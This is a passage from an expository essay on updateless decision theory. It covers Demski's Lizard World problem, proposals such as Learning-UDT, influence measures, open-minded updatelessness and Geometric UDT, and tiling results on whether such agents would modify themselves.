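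Evidence can still make λ and b irrelevant. If one act is better than another at h in every environment in the set, it has the better score whatever the values of λ and b. Suppose the company also publishes a trial result that is k times as likely if performance is good as if it is regular. The investor's odds of good against regular started between 1:2 and 3:2, so once k is above 2, betting on good is better in every environment. The payoff the investor would have received if performance had been bad no longer affects the choice, and a second investor with a somewhat different set would make the same bet.

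This depends on the endpoints of the set. Hill's investor has no information about how the remaining 2/3 divides, so she might allow any probability of good performance from 0 to 2/3. The environment at 0 never favours good, however large k becomes. She then bets on good if bad would have paid 10 and on regular if it would have paid nothing, no matter how strongly the trial result points to good. A world with probability zero has no effect on the choices of an agent with a single prior, but when an agent judges a set by its worst member, one environment that rules out the truth can determine what the agent does after any amount of evidence. A designer who wants a policy that works well under many priors therefore has to decide which priors to leave out.

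## Remote possibilities in a broad prior, and proposals to limit their hold

Hill's investor had to decide which probabilities to include in her set, whereas an agent with a single prior has to decide how much weight to give each possible world. A mistake in those weights can have lasting effects. Cora refused Omega after 100 tosses because of a one-dollar reward in a kind of world she knew she wasn't in. An agent whose prior covers a wide range of possible worlds is likely to find many such rewards, and researchers have proposed several ways to keep them from determining its behaviour.

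### Lizard World

Demski's example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. Let e be the prior probability that the agent will find itself there, and 1 − e the probability that it will find itself on Earth. The Lizards pay a reward B to an agent whose policy for life on Earth is the one an updating agent would follow. (Their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, since it rewards the agent in one world for what it would do in another, so they have to exempt it from the rule.)

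On Earth, Omega plays the usual game with a fair coin, and a policy of paying is worth 4,950. Judged by the prior, paying is therefore worth 4,950(1 − e) and refusing is worth eB. The agent refuses when

B > 4,950 × (1 − e)/e.

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Agent refuses Omega if the reward is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,950 |
| 0.1 | 44,550 |
| 0.001 | 4,945,050 |
| One in a million | about 4.95 billion |

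A lifetime of evidence on Earth doesn't change these figures. The Lizards respond to what the agent would do after seeing all that evidence, so e keeps its original value in the sum, just as heads kept its weight after six reports of tails.

The Lizards could reward any other behaviour in the same way. In the medical test, treating patients after a positive result was worth 2.7. If Lizards with a prior probability of 0.001 give a reward of more than about 2,700 to doctors who would withhold treatment on Earth, an updateless doctor withholds it. Nothing on Earth links one patient's treatment to another's result, but the Lizards in the doctor's prior link treatment on Earth to a reward elsewhere. Demski complains that such an agent ends up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

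If the Lizards pay B once for a whole life of refusing, the reward needed to make the agent refuse grows with the number of muggings it expects. Refusing 100 muggings costs 495,000 on Earth, so at e = 0.001 B has to exceed about 494.5 million. If they pay separately for each refusal, the reward needed per refusal doesn't depend on the number of muggings.

Demski uses the example to question the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega. An agent in a realistic setting has lived for a while and gathered enough evidence to recognise the problem it faces. The claim also assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the choice, which Demski finds implausible.

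### Why a prior fit for learning contains such worlds

The simplest remedy is to set e to zero, but this permanently excludes strange worlds that might turn out to be real. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior.

Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, which treats possible worlds as computer programs and gives a program of n bits a weight of roughly 2 to the power of −n. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for an Earth-like world needs 20 extra bits to add someone who rewards refusal on the real Earth. Its weight is then about a millionth of Earth's, and a reward above 5.2 billion makes the agent refuse. Doubling the reward adds at most about one bit to the program, and some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have very short descriptions. A bigger reward can therefore more than make up for the lower weight of the longer program.

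A cap on utility would help. If no reward can exceed 10 million, a single Lizard World can outweigh Omega's offer only when e is above about one in 2,000. Many worlds below that threshold can still together outweigh the offer if they reward the same behaviour.

Such a prior also contains worlds that reward paying, which offset the Lizards, but probably not exactly. Suppose the program that rewards refusal is one bit shorter than the program that rewards paying, so their weights are two in a million and one in a million, and both rewards are 10 billion. Refusing then gains a net 10,000 from these worlds, which is more than 4,950. In a different programming language the other program might be shorter, and the agent would pay, so the designer's choice of language would determine how the agent treats Omega for the rest of its life.

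### Two conditions that let an agent learn

Demski proposes two conditions that would rule this out. Let P₀ be the prior and Pₙ the prior conditioned on the agent's first n observations.

*Learning-UDT* requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must eventually satisfy P₀, as ordinary UDT does, and also every later stage, which is possible only if their recommendations eventually agree. They do agree when Omega tosses a fresh fair coin every week, because every stage before the latest toss recommends paying. They never agree when Omega keeps returning about a single toss, because P₀ recommends paying every week and any stage that already includes the result recommends refusing. So Learning-UDT is mainly a restriction on priors, which must not contain links that last for ever.

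*Eventual Learning* changes the decision rule instead. At time t the agent follows UDT using a stage of its prior that may lag behind what it knows, as long as the stage keeps advancing without limit. Suppose an agent always uses the stage from 52 weeks earlier. In the mugging with a single coin toss, it pays for 52 weeks and stops in the 53rd, when the stage it uses includes the toss for the first time. With a new toss each week, it pays every week. It can still use the past year's tosses to estimate the coin's bias, because that record is the same however the latest toss lands. Once it has had decisive evidence for more than a year that it is on Earth, the Lizards no longer influence its decisions.

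The lag can prevent useful trades. In the trade between wet and dry summers, an updateless agent could do without a contract because the trader could rely on it to hand over $60. If the payment falls due two years after the summer, an agent with a 52-week lag will have conditioned on the dry weather by then and will keep the money. A trader who foresees this won't trade with the agent. If the lag grew with the agent's age, the agent would honour older links, but it would still eventually stop honouring each one.

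Eventual Learning doesn't specify how quickly an agent must learn, so an agent that conditions on everything at once also satisfies it. Demski has in mind a slower agent that learns to pay Omega when the coins are independent. He doesn't claim that the condition is a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether any rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent meet the Learning-UDT condition and still handle muggings well, though he thinks Diffractor has made some progress.

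A commenter on his essay argues that an agent can't be both perfectly updateless and able to learn, and compares this conflict to the problem of *traps*, acts that can't be undone. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior to decide what is safe to try, so it will never discover some opportunities. The agent that gave the doubtful slot machine a 1/5 chance of paying was in a similar position.

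### Limits on influence

Demski's other route to learning keeps the updateless rule and limits how strongly the branches in the prior may be linked. Diffractor's *influence measure* is a tool for this. It is how much the agent's act after one history changes the probability of what it observes next after a different history. For example, if switching an act in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by three percentage points, the act's influence there is 0.03.

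Suppose the agent expects 1,000 weekly muggings with fresh coins, Lizard World has probability 0.001, and the reward there is 50 million. The expected value of the reward is then 0.001 × 50 million = 50,000, while paying Omega is worth about 4,945 per mugging. Suppose also that each week in which the agent would pay lowers its chance of the reward by some fixed amount. These amounts can't add up to more than 1, since the chance can't fall below zero. If the Lizards make them all equal, each is 0.001, so refusing in any one week is worth only 50 and the agent always pays. If they use larger amounts in fewer weeks, they can make refusing worth more than paying in at most ten weeks.

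This limit depends on an assumption that Diffractor calls local affineness: the effect of an act on a probability doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes elsewhere. The assumption fails for lizards who demand perfect obedience, because the agent's first payment forfeits the whole reward and later ones forfeit nothing more. An agent that starts from a policy of refusing and reconsiders one act at a time never starts to pay, because any single payment would lose 50,000 and gain 4,945. Paying in all 1,000 weeks would gain 4.9 million. UDT 1.0 got stuck on two red buttons in the same way.

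With influence measures, a designer can define precisely what it means for an agent to outgrow its earliest commitments, namely that the share of occasions on which those commitments outweigh the current situation shrinks towards zero over time. Even in well-behaved environments, that share may stay high along histories to which the prior assigned extremely low probability, and an agent with a poor prior may well be in such a history.

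In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor's rule evaluates an act by its effects on the future, on the past and on other branches. Another term accounts for an earlier self expecting its later self to undervalue early commitments. Every term except the one for future effects uses influence measures, and the calculation relies on cases of such influence being rare and on a limited budget for them.

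The imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that a designer who limits links in the prior must explain why reality limits them too, or else the designer is recommending a delusion. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that Lizard Worlds and endless muggings over one coin are both possible. He defends the limit as an assumption for studying how agents learn, much as learning theorists often assume that there are no traps. He also suspects that an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many such links at a time, so some limit may hold even if the designer doesn't impose one.

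### Revising the prior as awareness grows

A prior can also go wrong by leaving out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider an agent that discovers a possibility it had never conceived of. It can't condition on the discovery, because its prior gave the possibility no probability. They call an agent *closed-minded* if it ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

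Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). Alice plays against a predictor, who moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice would dare even if he dared, and otherwise dares. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever she would do.

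| Alice's answer to daring | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, so Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10. Suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but he dares, and she realises that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan, but if she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been at the start. If she treats the two types of predictor as equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks that few drivers would survive long with such a strategy and settles on 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares.

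She is still updateless in both cases. If she conditioned on having seen him dare, swerving would always look better, since daring could no longer make him swerve. Her choice depends on the revised prior, so two open-minded agents who set p by different principles will still act differently after the same surprise.

Open-mindedness also lets other agents exploit Alice. If a normal predictor knows that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve, it has a reason to dare, and Alice gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no rule can both be optimal by the revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer a rule that is optimal. An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded, for example if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

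One proposal for setting the new prior is to keep the old ratios, so that two possibilities at odds of 2:1 stay at 2:1 after a third joins them. Critics reply that the third possibility can itself be evidence about the other two. Keeping the ratios also wouldn't protect an agent from the Lizards. If the agent thought of Lizard World for the first time, heads and tails would stay at even odds, but it would still have to weigh the Lizards' reward.

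The proposal deals with possibilities that the prior omits, but the prior already contains Lizard World. To lower e, an agent would have to revise its principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should be able to do this and revisit their commitments, but they don't develop the idea. The difficulty is preventing self-serving revisions. For example, an agent that has just been asked for $100 has a motive to conclude that its prior should have given heads little weight.

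### Bargaining among hypotheses

Demski's 2024 essay also suggests treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. A world that tries to control the agent's behaviour everywhere else would be "too greedy", and a fair settlement might give it little. His *Geometric UDT* formalises this by having the agent maximise the product of the hypotheses' gains relative to the updating agent's policy, which any hypothesis can insist on.

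The motivating example is an AI that has to learn what humans value. Suppose they value either puppies or rainbows, the AI's prior gives each even odds, and the AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Puppies are harder to make, so a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Either universe is worth nothing if humans value the other.

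| Policy | If each hypothesis cares only about its own branch | If each cares equally about both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless AI learns what humans want and makes it. In the last column, the value under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would have made in the other branch. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a term he credits to Diffractor. With these hypotheses, the AI makes rainbows in both branches, even when it is certain that humans want puppies.

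The AI makes rainbows whenever its prior probability that humans want them is above 9/19, or about 0.474. An AI that started at 0.48 would always make rainbows and one that started at 0.47 would always make puppies, whatever humans turned out to want.

The bargaining rule prevents this. The fallback is the updating policy, which makes whatever humans value and scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would raise the first score to 200 but cut the second to 0, so the rule forbids it. The AI keeps to the updating policy, which is also optimal under a slightly different prior, with 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies. Demski calls the prior implied by the bargain "fair" and the original prior "honest".

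The same rule has a mixed effect when the parties are Earth and Lizard World. If the Lizards reward doctors who withhold treatment, the fallback is the updating policy, which is to treat after a positive result. Withholding would leave Earth worse off, so the doctor treats. But if the Lizards reward updating itself, the fallback already gives them everything they want. Paying Omega would gain 4,950 on Earth, but the Lizards would lose B, so they can veto it however small e and B are. The bargain keeps the agent from doing worse on Earth than an updating agent would, but it can also block the gains that updateless choice was supposed to bring.

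Demski acknowledges a related flaw. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, no policy can benefit both, so the product of gains is zero for every policy that harms neither. The rule then gives the fallback the same score as a policy that would help every other hypothesis. In a very broad set of hypotheses, each might have its opposite. Demski suggests that the agent could instead look for a policy that is best for a large coalition of hypotheses. A commenter noticed that the formula also needs a restriction on losses, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

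Another commenter rejected the premise. If both hypotheses really value outcomes the same way in either branch, the AI gains nothing by learning which hypothesis is true, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed for the case where the even odds describe what humans want. But he had in mind humans who have definite values and don't know them, and for them he wants a guarantee that holds whichever values are theirs. The commenter asked whether nosiness doesn't bring back the first case, since on either hypothesis humans would want their present values imposed in the other branch too. Demski partly conceded this, and I think the commenter's point survives his reply. The guarantee appeals mainly to people who want their values satisfied whatever those turn out to be, and under a nosy hypothesis humans don't want that.

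### The case for keeping the whole prior

Demski gives his imaginary critic a strong case against all these remedies. If an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only for a good reason, a remedy that makes it ignore a link also makes it ignore a reason it accepts. The critic adds that an agent has no better description of reality than its own prior. He cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent ranking possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions usually ranks its own highest.

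The critic's second argument is that the lag is unstable. Before Omega tosses the single coin, an agent with a 52-week lag knows that it will stop paying after a year. It currently expects each later week of payment to be worth 4,950 before discounting, so it has a reason to commit itself to keep paying or to remove the lag. Any agent that sometimes updates away a link has a similar reason if it can foresee the link.

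Another defence reinterprets the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each branch. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, a reply that appears to be Demski's describes updateless probabilities as more like a "caring measure". This fits Wei Dai's original rule, in which the probabilities of the world programs help represent the agent's preferences. On this reading, an agent with e = 0.5 cares as much about Lizard World as about Earth. Learning that it lives on Earth gives it no reason to care less about Lizard World, just as learning which country you were born in gives you no reason to stop caring about people in other countries.

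On the caring reading, the prior measures how much the agent cares about each world, so the agent isn't making a factual mistake. Ordinary learning doesn't refute this reading, since Ada would bet on the same coin whether her 1:9 odds expressed belief or concern. But the reading makes the choice of prior harder to defend. Hardly anyone cares about worlds in proportion to how briefly they can be described in a particular programming language, so a designer who installs such a prior gives the agent concerns that almost no one shares.

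Fixing a policy early is also risky when agents interact. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and each settles its demand before they meet. Each expects the other to accept $40, so each demands $60 and resolves not to soften, because an opponent could exploit an agent that softens. Neither lowers its demand even after seeing evidence that the other is firm, so both get nothing. Which later information should affect an agent's choices depends on its beliefs, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. The pressure to commit before a rival does makes this more likely.

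Defenders reply that an updateless agent can still use everything it learns, but this helps only if its earlier self foresaw what it would learn and judged it well. The two agents above exactly followed earlier judgements that were wrong.

### Not knowing one's own prior

Demski begins answering the critic with an example in which Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more. Levinstein's result doesn't exclude this, because it compares beliefs that the agent can write out in full, and Alice doesn't know Bob's beliefs in detail. She may trust her own future beliefs for the same reason. The critic replies that she can condition on those beliefs when she learns them, as she would on any other observation, without changing her prior. Demski objects that her present beliefs may be too small to contain every way her later ones could turn out.

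He then supposes that researchers have found the correct human utility function and can build a working updateless AI, and asks what prior they should give it. The critic wants exactly the human prior. A broader one would sacrifice human interests to worlds that people don't believe in, and a narrower one would miss trades that they would endorse. But nobody knows the human prior in detail. If researchers had narrowed it to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was right and act on that one, especially if a fifty-fifty mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe.

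Suppose one candidate gives Lizard World probability 0.5, the other gives it zero, and the reward is 20,000. The mixture gives it 0.25, so refusing Omega is worth 5,000 and paying about 3,713. An AI that is updateless about the candidates therefore refuses. It still refuses after learning that the second candidate was right, whereas an AI that switched to that candidate would pay.

Demski concludes that people are in the AI's position too, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. They should therefore update about that question even if they stay updateless about coins. He admits that he hasn't found the exact condition that separates the two. His argument does undermine the critic's assumption that an agent must trust its prior, because an agent may have good reason to think it was given a poor version of the prior it should have, but it doesn't settle how much weight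 Lizard World deserves.

### Whether such agents would change themselves

In 2024, Demski knew of no proof that updateless agents would avoid modifying themselves, so the critic's argument from stability was only a conjecture. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published sketches of such proofs. They say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it.

The argument for UDT 1.1 needs one main assumption, called Policy Fairness, that the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

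The theorem holds for any prior, including one full of Lizards. An agent that refuses Omega because of the Lizards would not want to become one that ignores them, so its stability is not evidence that its prior was sensible. Demski's Lizards satisfy the theorem's fairness assumption because they reward a policy. Lizards who inspected the agent's reasoning and rewarded only genuine updating would violate that assumption, and the agent might then want to rewrite itself into an updating agent.

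Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation fixes every act in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want proofs in which an agent can't predict exactly what it will do later. UDT 1.0 suits this better. Their main theorem for it assumes that:

1. each self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and can't force further modifications;
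2. modifying a response is worth the same as already having the modified response;
3. the agent expects its later choice of the best act to be worth at least as much as the best act it can now identify;
4. the agent is certain that its best response to one observation remains best when it also responds well to another;
5. the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The fourth excludes cases like the two buttons. They also expect some limit on self-modification to remain in any realistic theorem, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea.

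The proofs assume a coherent prior, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't start with one. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for an agent that relies on one to act on what it would have committed to at the outset. Demski and colleagues want a bad starting point to matter less as better information arrives, and they conjecture that extra conditions on the inductor would achieve this. An earlier attempt with Martín Soto produced no tiling theorem, and they don't consider the resulting version of UDT very good.

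In notes from October 2025, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2025) says that Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. In the version that followed, the agent assigns every act some chance of disrupting its computation, and self-modifying acts are no longer a special class that always works as intended.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned and undated research notes, tries to weaken the third assumption. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself then shrinks to zero too. The main version of the proof still assumes that the agent's choice after one observation carries no information about its choice after another. The notes propose avoiding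 this assumption by either accepting a policy that isn't the best overall or requiring the agent to explore. Until others have checked the proofs, the notes are best read as an indication of where the problem lies.
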